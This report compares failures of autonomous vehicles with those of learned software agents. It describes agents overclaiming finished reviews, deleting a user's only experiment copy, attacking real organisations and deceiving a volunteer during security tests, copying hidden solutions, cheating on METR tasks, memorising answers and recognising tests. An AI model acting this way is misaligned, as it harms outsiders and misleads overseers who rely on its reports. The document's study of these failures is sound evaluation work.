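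Getting up was especially hard for Atlas, the humanoid that several teams used, because it was top-heavy and had weak arms. A fall could also cause serious damage. IEEE Spectrum's *DARPA Robotics Challenge* shows one team's Atlas leaking hydraulic fluid after it fell while getting out of a car. Robots with wheels or tracks also fell, including CHIMP, which was supposed to make falling a minor concern.

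Atkeson and colleagues estimate that if nobody could have gone in to rescue the robots, only two of the teams that attempted every task would have had a useful or even surviving robot after both days. One was CHIMP's team and the other was their own, which entered an Atlas. The conclusion favors their own team, but others can check the criterion behind it, which is whether a person had to handle the robot.

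Operators on all of the top six teams made major errors that led to a fall, a long delay or a failed task. The researchers found no evidence that robots fell because they moved too fast, but the time limit put pressure on the operators, who made mistakes when they hurried. The researchers had entered the contest expecting the robots to be the main problem, but came to think the operators were. Removing the operators would not have solved this, because they were also responsible for much of what went well.

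The teams knew most of the tasks in advance and practised on replicas of the course, but small differences and errors could still make a robot fail. A slightly longer drill bit caused trouble for the winning team, KAIST. Another team's robot misjudged the height of the ground by 4 centimetres and fell. Atkeson and colleagues had often met such problems in DARPA's earlier Learning Locomotion programme, where behaviours that worked perfectly in the laboratory failed on a supposedly identical set-up at a DARPA test site. Three teams had software bugs that they had missed despite extensive testing. A vehicle or robot can therefore fail on a course that its developers know well, because the physical conditions are never exactly the same twice.

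Atkeson's team prevented several falls by having its robot freeze when the software detected that the robot was about to push itself over. The operator then had time to move it back into a stable position. Freezing worked because the robot could still stand and someone was available to help. In an unsupervised run, the software would also have to return the robot to a stable position.

### Robotaxis on public roads

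Robotaxis now drive without anyone at the wheel, though remote workers can still advise them. Their developers know the cities and map the streets, but they don't control the weather, the roadworks or other road users. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, publishes records of safety recalls. For a robotaxi company, a recall usually means changing software instead of bringing cars to a workshop. The records describe what the cars did but rarely include whether the developer had tested the condition beforehand, so they can show that the software was unprepared but not whether the developer had tried to prepare it.

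In April 2026, an empty Waymo car in San Antonio drove onto a flooded road with a speed limit of 40 mph. The water swept it into a creek, and crews recovered it four days later, according to WPXI's *Waymo recalls 3,800 robotaxis after glitch caused vehicles to enter flooded roads* (2026). Another empty Waymo had become stuck in high water in the same city 16 days before the incident.

According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), a car on a faster road might slow but not stop after detecting a lane that could be too flooded to cross. This suggests a wrong decision more than a failure to notice the water. TerraMax made the opposite mistake in 2004, when it backed away from harmless bushes.

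The recall covered 3,791 vehicles, and regulators estimated that all of them had the defect, according to Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue*. A fault in a desert vehicle usually affected only that vehicle, but cars in a fleet share software, so one accident can reveal a weakness in thousands of them. On the day of the accident, Waymo tightened its weather restrictions and changed its maps while a permanent fix was still in development. These measures limited the conditions in which the cars had to drive but did not make them better at handling floods.

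Two other recalls involved obstacles that an ordinary street map might not show. In 2025, Waymo recalled an older version of its software after its cars hit chains, gates and similar barriers without injuring anyone, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034*. In June 2026, it recalled 3,871 driving systems that could enter freeway construction zones, according to NHTSA's *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones* (2026). Some of the cars had driven past signs saying the ramp was closed, according to CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*.

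Failures around school buses were less visible. In the US, drivers generally have to wait while a stopped school bus has its stop arm out. On 22 September 2025, a Waymo car slowed to 5 mph for a bus and then drove on before the arm retracted, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084*. The car hit nothing and did not break down, so a test that counted only crashes and breakdowns would have recorded a success. Waymo found the incident by monitoring its cars in the field.

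The affected software entered service on 20 August 2025, and Waymo said it had fully installed a correction by 17 November. But its cars kept passing stopped school buses after the recall of 3,067 vehicles (Wilson, 2026, *Waymo under NHTSA recall query for school bus*). In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the correction had worked. The agency said most of the reported incidents had happened after the correction, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*.

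This shows that the correction did not solve the problem, though it may have had some effect. The faulty software had been in use for about three months before the correction, and almost a year passed between the correction and the inquiry. If the cars had kept making the mistake at the same rate, about 80% of the incidents would have come after the correction. If the rate had halved, about two-thirds still would have. To measure the effect, the regulator would need to know how many stopped school buses the cars met in each period.

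### When stopping is dangerous

For most of these vehicles, stopping was the safest response to trouble. SciAutonics I was useless while it stood beside its route, but it was unlikely to hurt anyone. The Waymo in San Antonio would have been safer if it had stopped before the water. At the Robotics Challenge, CHIMP was driving a car when its operators lost their connection to it, and it crashed. Atkeson and colleagues argue that the robot could easily have stopped by itself.

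However, a car that stops on a busy road can create a new danger. On the evening of 31 March 2026, more than 100 robotaxis operated by the Chinese company Baidu stopped in Wuhan, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Passengers stranded in moving traffic after robotaxi outage in China's Wuhan* (2026). Some stopped in the middle lane of an elevated ring road with traffic passing on both sides. Passengers could open the doors from inside, but some were afraid to get out. The Standard's *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* cites local media reports that some people were stuck for nearly two hours. Police reported no injuries.

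The police blamed a system failure without explaining it. A Chinese commentary, 凤凰网科技's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), claims that the cars lost contact with Baidu's computers, which triggered a safety rule that made them stop where they were. It also claims that other drivers hit some of the stopped cars. Neither claim is an official finding. Baidu had resumed service in some outlying districts by September but had still not published the cause, according to FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026).

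If the commentary is right, each car correctly followed a safety rule that was unsuitable for a ring road. Stopping on a quiet street might have caused only a delay. Because the cars shared a connection, a problem that would have affected one car affected the whole city. Many of Waymo's cars had also stopped during a power cut in San Francisco the previous December.

凤凰网科技 reports that a draft Chinese safety standard, completed in June 2026, would require a car to respond sensibly on its own when communication or remote assistance fails. An evaluator could test this by cutting the connection without warning the developer, on a closed course with moving traffic. The scoring rule would have to consider where the car stops and whether it could have reached the side of the road first. Cutting the connection to many cars at once would also be useful, because a car that can pull over safely when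 alone may be unable to do so if other cars have taken the space.

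## How do learned software agents fail, and how does that differ?

When a desert vehicle hit a wall or got stuck on a rock, its run was over, and everyone could see that it had failed. A software agent can usually keep going after an equally serious mistake, and its final message may look just like one from a successful run. Researchers have to read the record of the agent's steps to find out what went wrong.

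### Mistakes that do not stop the run

In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied 2,518 such records. The agents repaired software, worked in a terminal (a window for typing commands) or analysed biological data. Two annotators independently looked for the first mistake in each run. A step counted as a mistake only if it led away from a solution and the agent already had enough information to avoid it. The annotators mostly agreed on whether a run contained a mistake and where it was.

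After its first mistake, an agent solved the task in only 30.5% of runs. In 38.5%, it never noticed the mistake. Recovery depended on the task and on how much feedback the environment gave. The software-repair agents often overlooked their mistakes but recovered anyway, because the environment exposed them. The terminal agents were better at noticing mistakes but got less feedback and tended to stay stuck.

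Mistakes also led to more mistakes. A step was roughly 11 to 14 times more likely to be wrong after a wrong step than after a correct one. If the delivery robot turned into the wrong street, it would fail at every door there, although it had made only one real error. The most common mistakes in the study were invalid actions, and most of these followed from an earlier error in reasoning or planning. An agent that keeps trying actions that fail may therefore have gone wrong long before the first failed action. The finer details of this analysis are less certain, because an AI model sorted the mistakes into 78 types and a second model often chose a different type.

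A run that passes can still do damage. One agent ran out of disk space while building a project, so it deleted the largest directory it could find. That directory held the only copy of an experiment that had been running for weeks. The scorer marked the task as solved because it checked only the project.

Agents often have the information they need to correct themselves. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) examines 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. In 72% of them, the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases, or about 60 runs, no agent acted on it. Because the sample includes only failures, it can't show how often agents do act on such evidence and save the run. Returning the agents to an earlier state would have been enough to save 35 of the runs.

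### Wrong rules for an unfamiliar game

In May 2026, ARC Prize published an analysis of 160 replays of GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 playing the public ARC-AGI-3 games. Its staff wrote a correct strategy for each game, had coding agents compare the models' reasoning with that strategy, and checked the findings by hand.

Most often, the models identified what a key did but not how it helped solve the game. In one game, the player has to turn a container and dip it in paint to reproduce a pattern. Opus 4.7 had found the keys for turning the container and applying the paint by its sixth move, but it never combined them into a plan, and it scored 0%.

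The models also mistook new games for old ones, although the designers had tried to avoid any resemblance. In their reasoning, they mentioned Tetris, Frogger and Pong, among others. GPT-5.5 mistook a game about combining keys for Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball against bricks. The models wasted moves acting on such theories.

Early success could reinforce a mistaken theory. Opus 4.7 finished the first level of another game in 37 moves while acting on the false assumption that a click teleported its character. The level was easy enough that the error didn't matter. The second level required matching shapes and pushing them, but Opus built on the same assumption and never recovered. An evaluator who saw only the completed first level would have concluded that the model understood the game.

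Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 scored almost equally poorly, but for different reasons. Opus 4.7 quickly settled on a theory and acted on it, even when the theory was wrong. GPT-5.5 considered more theories, sometimes including the right one, but rarely turned them into a plan. This comparison is tentative because ARC Prize doesn't report how often each type of failure occurred. The ordinary test also did not return GPT-5.5's reasoning, so ARC Prize used a special mode that prompted the model to explain itself, which may have changed how it played.

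Some failures that look like an inability to learn may come from the harness. After OpenAI turned on two memory settings, GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels of a game. OpenAI says no leading model on the leaderboard had got past the first level. ARC Prize reported that by September, GPT-6 Astra, using a harness with similar memory features, needed fewer moves than the human baseline on 96% of levels. The failures in the May analysis were therefore specific to particular models in a particular harness, rather than a lasting limit on what learned agents can do.

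### Six days on a research question

Unlike a game, research often has no fixed rules or definite end, so an agent also has to judge whether its approach is worth pursuing and when its work is good enough. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, using what they call shadow evaluations. They gave an agent the central question of an unpublished paper, whose findings the agent could neither look up nor remember from training. The paper's original authors then reviewed the agent's answer as they would a conference submission.

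The two papers were submissions to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One was about whether researchers can break down a language model's personality into separate traits and control them by changing the model's weights. The other was about building a detector that warns users when a type of model that makes predictions from tables of data becomes less accurate on new data. Opus 4.8 worked on each question in the OpenClaw harness for up to six days. It had $3,000 for model calls, further credit for experiments, its own computer and web access.

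The original authors phrased the questions without hinting at promising approaches. The evaluators allowed themselves to improve the harness in ways that would help with any machine learning research, but not with either question in particular, and they recorded every intervention. They intervened in three ways: they patched a fault in OpenClaw that crashed the sessions, extended the five-day deadline by 24 hours, and asked the agents to rewrite their papers more clearly.

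Under a strict ban on help, these runs would not count as unsupervised. But the extra day and the request for a rewrite should only have improved the papers, so they are unlikely to explain why the papers failed. If the authors had accepted the papers, the evaluators would have had to work out how much this help contributed. The fault in OpenClaw may have done some harm, because the agent lost part of its working memory each time it occurred. This happened 14 times in the detector run and five times in the personality run, yet the two papers were similarly poor.

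The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, ran hundreds of experiments on rented processors and solved every technical problem except the OpenClaw fault. Most of the collaborators Kirgis and colleagues surveyed beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they could not fix.

Both papers were still clear rejections. On a scale from 1 to 6, the personality paper received a 2 and the detector paper a 1. The original authors found the initial ideas reasonable and similar to their own early ones, but criticised the choice of data, the reasoning and the writing. Viet Nguyen, an author of the original detector paper, called it "a huge leap" for the agent to conclude that no signal inside the model could help after it had tested a few without success.

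The agents gave up on their best ideas too early. The personality agent had set aside 42 hours for exploration but settled on a method after five. The detector agent tried and rejected six approaches within 14 hours, using experiments too small to show whether the approaches could work. With more than 100 hours left, it abandoned the search and wrote a paper arguing that what it was supposed to build was impossible. The task may have encouraged this, since it required a paper and gave the agent no way to report that it had found nothing.

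The agents also responded to criticism the same way each time, adding caveats and narrowing their claims instead of redesigning the experiments. A separate AI reviewer, which saw only the finished paper, did not recommend acceptance in any of about fifteen rounds. Revising this way is a slower version of repeating a failed action, and it is harder to detect because each draft differs from the last.

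Over time, the agents stopped following instructions they had acknowledged at the start. They ignored the rules on how long to explore, and only one used the paid review that each had received. Both papers ran onto a tenth page, and exceeding the nine-page limit would have disqualified them at the conference. Both agents finished with more than half of their $3,000 unspent.

Kirgis and colleagues suspect that agents lose track of instructions when their harness condenses a long history. A higher failure rate in longer runs is not good evidence of this, because difficult tasks take longer and also fail more often. *Failure as a Process* (2026) cites Mehtiyev and Assunção's study of 9,374 runs, in which the link between longer runs and failure reversed once they accounted for task difficulty. An evaluator could test whether run length causes the problem by giving an agent the same instruction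 early in some runs and late in others.

To check whether OpenClaw or Opus 4.8 had caused the failures, Kirgis and colleagues repeated the detector project with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex. This agent found better data but again ran experiments that were too small and contributed nothing new. It also mismanaged its budget in the opposite way, spending all $3,000 in just over two days and leaving almost 100 hours unused.

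Five runs on two questions are thin evidence for a general claim about AI research, and two of the runs were pilots. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers and had already answered the questions in their own way. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of them are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace. In a fairer comparison, reviewers would also score human-written papers on the same questions, without knowing whether a person or an AI wrote each one. But the low scores don't rest on the reviewers' taste alone, because the AI reviewers had raised many of the same objections and the page counts are easy to verify.

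The study also doesn't show that agents fail at every long project. Some of the same researchers had earlier used OpenClaw with Opus 4.6 to build and publish an iPhone app. An agent building an app can check whether each part runs, but no program could check whether the research agents were pursuing a weak idea.

### Reporting work that nobody did

Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that the agents hid or misrepresented experiments in their papers. Subagents, helpers that the main agent starts for part of the work, made up or misreported results five times. The main agent had instructions to check their work and caught all five.

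Agents are often less honest about routine work. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, asked agents based on twelve models to review sets of files, such as a company's billing software or a collection of mathematical proofs. The files were short enough for the models to read in full, and nobody tampered with the agents' tools. The evaluators compared each final report with the record of what the agent had opened. They leniently counted a file as read if the agent had seen a single line unique to it.

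In 774 of 1,140 runs (67.9%), the agent left at least one file unread. It falsely claimed a complete review in 409 of these runs and did not mention the unread files in another 213, so 80.4% of the incomplete reviews were reported misleadingly. Someone who relied on these reports could have missed serious problems. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review overlooked planted faults about 1.8 times as often as agents that had read every file.

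The models' reports were misleading in different ways. Of Grok 4.6's 82 incomplete reviews, only eight made an explicit false claim, but 54 were silent about the gap. None of Claude Opus 5's 61 were silent, but 36 made a false claim. An evaluator who looked only for false statements would rate Grok much too favourably. Smyth and colleagues, who used another AI model to classify the reports, claim only that the reports contradicted or left out what the agents had done, not that the agents intended to deceive anyone.

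False reports are also common when a website misleads the agent. *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (2026) describes tests on websites that the evaluators had altered. Four of the six agents that read web pages as text declared the task complete in nearly every altered run, and 54% to 85% of those runs had failed. In one failed run, Gemini 3.1 Pro tried to return a purchase, received a forged confirmation, and declared the task finished without checking the order. These rates come from deliberate traps, so agents should do better on ordinary websites.

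In other conditions, false claims are rare. In one set-up in *The Unreliable Progress Bar* (2026), premature claims of completion ended only 1.6% of runs, while 22.7% ended because the agent left out a progress marker that the evaluator's software required. Many of the runs with a missing marker stopped well before the agent could have claimed to be finished, which may partly explain why premature claims were so rare. A strict reporting rule can also cause failures, because the software may stop an agent that is doing the work correctly.

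### Actions outside the task

An agent can also pursue its goal by means that nobody authorised. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, found this during a routine security test in July 2026. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute had run one challenge 122 times with seven models. AISI counted 19 actions against real people or organisations on the live internet, spread across 10 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

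Mythos 5 acted outside its task in nine of its 43 runs, but this is not a reliable failure rate. Most of the 19 actions outside the task were part of one sustained effort by one agent, and the runs were not independent because later agents found and used things that an earlier one had left online. In the most serious case, an agent tried to deceive a volunteer into accepting harmful code for a public software project. The volunteer refused, and AISI found no evidence of harm.

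AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' protective filters, conditions that ordinary customers do not get. In some runs, a faulty prompt also made the challenge appear unsolvable within the intended limits. That can't be the whole explanation, because agents also crossed the limits in runs with correct instructions. Nobody had told the agents to leave outsiders alone, because AISI had not previously thought it necessary.

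Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a different mistake by the evaluators. The prompts told the models that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration left it open. In six of the 141,006 runs that Anthropic reviewed, a model broke into systems belonging to three real organisations. For much of the time, the models believed these systems were part of the exercise. Anthropic considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' values. That description fits less well for the four runs in which Opus 4.7 recognised that the systems were real and continued anyway. A newer research model stopped when it reached the same conclusion.

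The two totals can't show whether AISI's or Anthropic's tests were safer, because AISI gave its agents internet access on purpose, while Anthropic searched a huge number of runs in which a model might have gained it by accident.

### Software agents and vehicles compared

| | Vehicles and robots | Software agents |
|---|---|---|
| Is the failure visible? | Usually at once, though a car can break a traffic rule unnoticed | Often only after someone checks the result or reads the record |
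| Does it end the run? | Usually | Often not, and the run may even pass |
| Does the system report success? | DARPA judged the desert vehicles by where they got to, not by a report | Often, including after many failures |
| Do identical copies fail alike? | They share software faults, but physical conditions vary | They share tendencies, but the same task can end differently each time |
| What does it cost to repeat a run? | About $340,000 per vehicle in the 2005 race, less with shared robots | About $470 for one game with GPT-6 Astra, or up to $3,000 plus computing for a research project |
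| What harm can leave the test area? | Little, if the course is closed and a crew can stop the vehicle | Attacks on outside computers and deception of outsiders, if the agent is online |

In the desert races, DARPA relied on a closed course and crews that could stop the vehicles. AISI could also stop its agents quickly, and it ended all the runs within an hour of its security alert. But nobody was watching the agents as they worked. The unauthorised actions began on 25 July, and AISI noticed them on 28 July only because of unusual network traffic. At Anthropic, the earliest incidents happened in April and were discovered in July. AISI now plans to monitor such tests in real time and to restrict the agents' internet access more tightly.

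A crew following a software agent would have a harder job than DARPA's. Anyone can see a truck heading for a cliff, but deleting a large directory to free up space looks sensible to someone who doesn't know what it contains. Rahman and colleagues asked six leading AI models to find the first mistake in finished runs. The best results were 26.8% for software repair and 32.3% for terminal work. A much smaller model they trained for this purpose did better. Using it to choose among several attempts at each terminal task raised the success rate from 81.8% to 90.2%.

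An evaluator can keep an agent inside the test area without understanding its reasoning, by using a program that blocks every connection except those on an approved list. This would limit the kind of harm that AISI found, although it would not have saved the deleted experiment. Stopping an agent also doesn't undo what it has already done. AISI had to ask GitHub, where the agent had posted its code, to help remove what was left.

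### Body or learning?

The systems in the table differ both in whether they have a body and in how their software was made. Most of the vehicles in DARPA's early races relied heavily on hand-written rules, while the software agents rely on trained models. Some of the contrasts come from having a body. A truck lying on its side can't continue, whether a programmer wrote its software or the software learned from data. Software agents can keep working after a serious mistake because nothing like gravity or soft sand stops them.

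How visible an agent's mistake is depends on whether it leaves evidence that someone is likely to check, not just on whether the agent has a body. Waymo's cars passed stopped school buses without hitting anything, so no collision revealed the mistake. A coding agent's mistake can be obvious within seconds if it makes a program crash.

Learned agents that control robots also make false claims of success. In *CodeActionBench* (2026), agents wrote code to move objects with a robot and had to judge from camera images and other readings whether they had succeeded, without seeing the scorer's verdict. Astra wrongly claimed success in 15.0% of its failed attempts, and two configurations of Opus did so in 34.2% and 26.8%. Some learned agents instead fail to report success. In *Done, But Not Sure* (2026), agents had to move around, complete a task and report that they were done. The model InternVL3.5-38B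 reached the goal in 399 attempts but failed to report it in 201 of them, and mostly kept moving instead.

A hand-written program can also make false reports. If developers had programmed the delivery robot to report a delivery whenever its position matched the address, an error in the position would produce a false report. But a programmer could find the rule that caused it. The teams behind Talos and Skynet, for example, traced part of their collision to a speed threshold. A learned agent's failure is harder to trace to a cause. Kirgis and colleagues had complete logs but still disagree about whether their agents lacked creativity or had locked themselves into an early idea. Vehicles that use trained networks, such as those in RACER, are also hard to diagnose, so the difficulty comes from learning and not from the lack of a body.

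Two identical vehicles never meet exactly the same sand and light, so even fixed software can produce different results. A software agent can receive exactly the same files twice and still behave differently, because its model's outputs vary. Smyth and colleagues ran Opus 5 on five tasks, 20 times each. It read every file in 39 runs, admitted a gap in 25 and falsely claimed a complete review in 36. These counts are not multiples of 20, so repeated runs of at least one task must have ended differently. A vehicle with a similar model on board would vary for both reasons, so its evaluator would need more repetitions, and each would cost far more than a software run.

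How far a system can spread harm depends mainly on what it can reach. A hand-written program with an internet connection can also damage computers outside the test, but its developers can read its code to see what it can do. Learned agents are harder to contain because they may find ways out that nobody programmed or foresaw. A delivery robot controlled by such an agent could need a crew to stop it on the street and a restricted connection to keep it from acting elsewhere.

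## Can the test be kept hidden from the agent itself?

In its 2005 desert race, DARPA only had to keep the route from the people who built the vehicles. Stanley, the winning car, had no connection to DARPA's computers and no software that would search them for the route file. Evaluators of a capable software agent have to withhold the test conditions from the agent as well as from its developer. The agent works with files, programs and sometimes the internet, so it may come across the answers, study the scorer or recognise that it is taking a test.

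Suppose a learned agent controls the delivery robot, and the company has never seen the street. The evaluator, however, has left a list of the ten doors' positions on a computer the robot can reach. The robot reads the list, drives straight to each door and earns ten points. It may have broken no rule, since nobody told it to leave the list alone, but the ten points don't show that it can find doors on an unfamiliar street.

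### Auditing finished runs

A score supports a claim about an ability only if the agent needed that ability to earn the score. In *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?*, Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026) call this condition protocol validity. To find out how often tests fail it, they audited 2,385 records of finished runs from 15 agent benchmarks.

For each run, the audit uses the task's rules, the record of the agent's actions, the work it submitted and its score. A program first flags suspicious events, such as the agent opening a file it was not supposed to see. An AI model then judges whether the test exposed a shortcut, whether the agent used it, and whether the scorer gave credit for the result. The auditors check the model's verdict against the original records. If an agent opens an answer file but doesn't use it, the run does not count as faulty. A run can count as faulty even when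 the agent does nothing if the scorer is broken, as when one benchmark gave full marks for an empty summary.

The audit found faults in 431 runs, or 18%. Of these, 331 were in Frontier Science, a set of research questions, mostly because agents found the paper behind a question and copied its solution. That is 67% of the 494 Frontier Science runs audited. The audit included only passing runs from 960 attempts at Frontier Science, so about a third of those attempts passed with the help of a fault. AutoLab, a set of research and engineering tasks, had faults in 24 of 36 runs. No other group had a fault rate above 22%, and five had no faults. For five of the benchmarks, including three versions of SWE-bench, the auditors had selected runs that already looked suspicious, so those rates don't apply to the benchmarks as a whole.

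Five internal test suites, apparently belonging to Tencent, where several of the researchers work, had only three faulty runs out of 981. These suites may be better protected, or the audit may have missed their faults, and outsiders can't check which. In 53 Frontier Science runs that people had labelled by hand, the AI judge missed nine of 38 copied solutions and wrongly flagged two of 12 honest ones, so the count for Frontier Science is probably too low.

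One of the clearest cases comes from SWE-bench Pro, a set of long programming tasks based on real open-source projects. Claude Opus 4.8 had to repair the way Ansible, a program for managing computers, connects to other machines. The agent read the reference solution and the hidden tests, both of which were accessible from its workspace. It ran the hidden tests, confirmed that its files were identical to the reference, and submitted the official repair as its own work. This run therefore can't show whether Opus 4.8 could have written the repair itself. Keeping the task secret from Anthropic would not have helped, because the agent could still have read the solution from its workspace.

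Shao and colleagues estimated how much such shortcuts raise a score by comparing results with and without them. On Frontier Science, runs that closely matched the source paper averaged 0.85 out of 1, and the others averaged 0.40. Some of this difference may have other causes if the agents found papers more easily for some questions than for others. Four other comparisons, two of them from another benchmark's developers, showed increases of 0.62 to 1.00. The researchers don't give an average for agent benchmarks because they had a suitable comparison in only these five cases.

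### Three scores from the same runs

An evaluator who detects a shortcut still has to decide how to score the run. METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, faced this decision in June when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (METR, 2026).

METR measures a model's 50% time horizon, the length of task that the model completes half the time. Task length is the time a person would need, not the time the model spends working, as eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* explains. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, METR gave GPT-5.6 Sol more than 100 programming tasks that take people between a few minutes and a whole day, then estimated its time horizon from the results.

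METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits faults in the test environment or uses methods that the task forbids. In one task, for example, Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often than with any other public model it had tested in the same harness. Its estimate depended on what it did with those runs:

| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
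|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual method) | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Drop | about 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | none given |

A model that solves three of ten long tasks honestly, fails three and cheats on four would have a success rate of 30% if cheating counts as failure, 50% if the evaluator drops the runs with cheating and 70% if cheating counts as success. The differences in METR's table are much larger because a time horizon is the task length at which success falls to 50%. If a model still passes most of the longest tasks, that length exceeds any task in the test, and the evaluator has to extrapolate.

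METR considered none of the three figures robust. Counting cheating as failure can understate a model's ability, because the model might have solved some of those tasks honestly. Counting it as success treats finding an answer as the same as working it out, and it produced a figure far beyond the range in which METR trusts its tasks. Dropping the runs left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate. All three figures also depend on how much of the cheating METR detected. METR adds that how prompts and tasks are worded can affect how often a model cheats.

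METR still concluded that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models at software and research tasks. It based this judgement on other benchmark results, which OpenAI had shared, and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities.

### A mistaken belief about the scorer

Agents may try to find out how a scorer works even if this doesn't improve their scores. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a hacking test broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that they seemed mainly to want to understand how the scorer worked, not to steal the answers. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that most of them already had the correct answer but believed the scorer would also check how they had obtained it. The scorer did not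 check this, so the attack didn't improve their scores.

### Overfitting by repeated trial

An agent can also undermine a test without looking for anything hidden. If it sees its score after every attempt, it can tune its work to the test, just as developers can.

Askarbekuly, Al Mdfaa and colleagues (2026), in *Autoresearch with Coding Agents*, had two coding agents write and improve a program without human help, keeping a change only if it improved the score. The program received error-prone transcripts of people reciting the Quran. It had to identify the verses, divide the transcript by verse and reject recordings that were not recitations. The score was the sum of the error rates for these three tasks, so lower was better. A program that rejected every recording scored 2.

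In the first study, Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex made three runs each, with a limit of 30 experiments or one hour per run. The agents saw their scores on all 258 recordings, and whenever the program failed, they received a report with the correct verses. All six runs arrived at the same basic method. Claude Code stopped after 12 or 13 experiments with an average score of 0.078, while Codex ran 16 to 30 experiments and reached 0.007.

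Codex gained much of its advantage by memorising answers. Its programs contained between 19 and 41 specific verse numbers, while Claude Code's contained none. One of Codex's programs checked for one particular garbled transcript and returned the answer for it. The instructions did not forbid memorising answers, and doing so raised the score.

In the second study, the researchers gave the agents 151 recordings and kept 107 for scoring the finished programs. They told both agents about the hidden recordings, removed the correct verses from the failure reports and isolated the runs from one another. This time none of the programs contained memorised verse numbers. Because the researchers made all four changes at once, they can't tell how much each one contributed.

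After the first study, the researchers had expected Codex's work to transfer badly to new recordings, but it did better than Claude Code's on the main part of the task, identifying and dividing verses. Its average error there was 0.085 on the hidden recordings, compared with 0.121 for Claude Code. With all three error rates included, Codex's average was worse, at 0.251 against 0.121, but only because one of its programs accepted a recording that was not a recitation. The hidden set contained only two such recordings, so this mistake added 0.5 to that program's error score.

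The same mistake affects another prediction, which the researchers wrote down before the second study and considered confirmed. They expected the gap between visible and hidden scores to be much larger for Codex than for Claude Code, and the average gaps were 0.231 for Codex and 0.052 for Claude Code. Without the one wrongly accepted recording, Codex's gap would have been about 0.065.

The second study doesn't show that memorising answers is harmless. Codex wrote new programs for that study, and the researchers couldn't score the old programs on unseen recordings because the agents had already worked with all 258. The researchers also stress that three runs per agent on one task can't establish how either agent generally behaves.

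They derive five design rules from their experience:

1. Score the finished work on data that the agent never sees.
2. Keep correct answers out of the feedback.
3. Isolate runs through the way the environment is built, without relying on instructions. One Codex run had read another agent's unfinished solution through a shared history of file changes, and the researchers had to discard it.
4. Check the agent's own memory features. Claude Code had twice saved notes for future runs, although no later run read them.
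5. Report each part of the score separately, and write down predictions beforehand.

### Recognising a test

Even if the agent cannot access the answers, the scorer or earlier runs, it still sees the task, which may look like a test. Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested.

Researchers can measure how well a model recognizes tests by showing it records of tests and of real use and asking which are which. They usually report AUROC, the probability that the model rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen piece of real use. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect recognition gives 1. In 2025, Needham and colleagues found values of up to 0.83 across nine leading models, and up to 0.95 for records of agents at work. In *EvalDetectBench* (2026), Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues used different records and found values between 0.76 and 0.89 for 12 models.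 The newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each scored higher than the same company's older ones.

The wording of the question can greatly change the result. GPT-5.4 classified at most 5% of records from a software-repair benchmark as tests when Li and colleagues asked about the motive behind them, but more than 89% when they asked where the same records came from.

A model that can recognise a test when asked may not consider the possibility while it works. Li and colleagues therefore treat their results as an upper limit on how often models notice tests unprompted. Counting how often a model mentions a test in its reasoning gives a lower limit, and these counts vary widely. In 2025, Apollo Research found such remarks in up to a third of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's runs in tests of deceptive behaviour, and Anthropic reported that the rate for Sonnet 4.5 rose from 20% to 80% during training.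 But *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026) reported rates below 5% in every condition for 11 of 15 models.

A model may recognise a test without mentioning it. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) studied six open models. At least 93.9% of each model's answers to test questions contained no sign that the model was aware of being tested. Yet the models' internal activity differed between test questions and real conversations, and this difference hardly predicted which answers would mention a test.

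It is unclear how much an agent's behaviour changes when it suspects a test. In *SayDo* (2026), models controlled simulated robots in hazardous tasks. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the runs where its reasoning suggested that it suspected a test, and in 39% of its other runs. Suspicion may have made the model more careful, but the tests that were easier to recognise may also have had more obvious dangers. In one run, a model reasoned that it was in a simulated test and that refusing might be correct, but still carried out the dangerous instruction.

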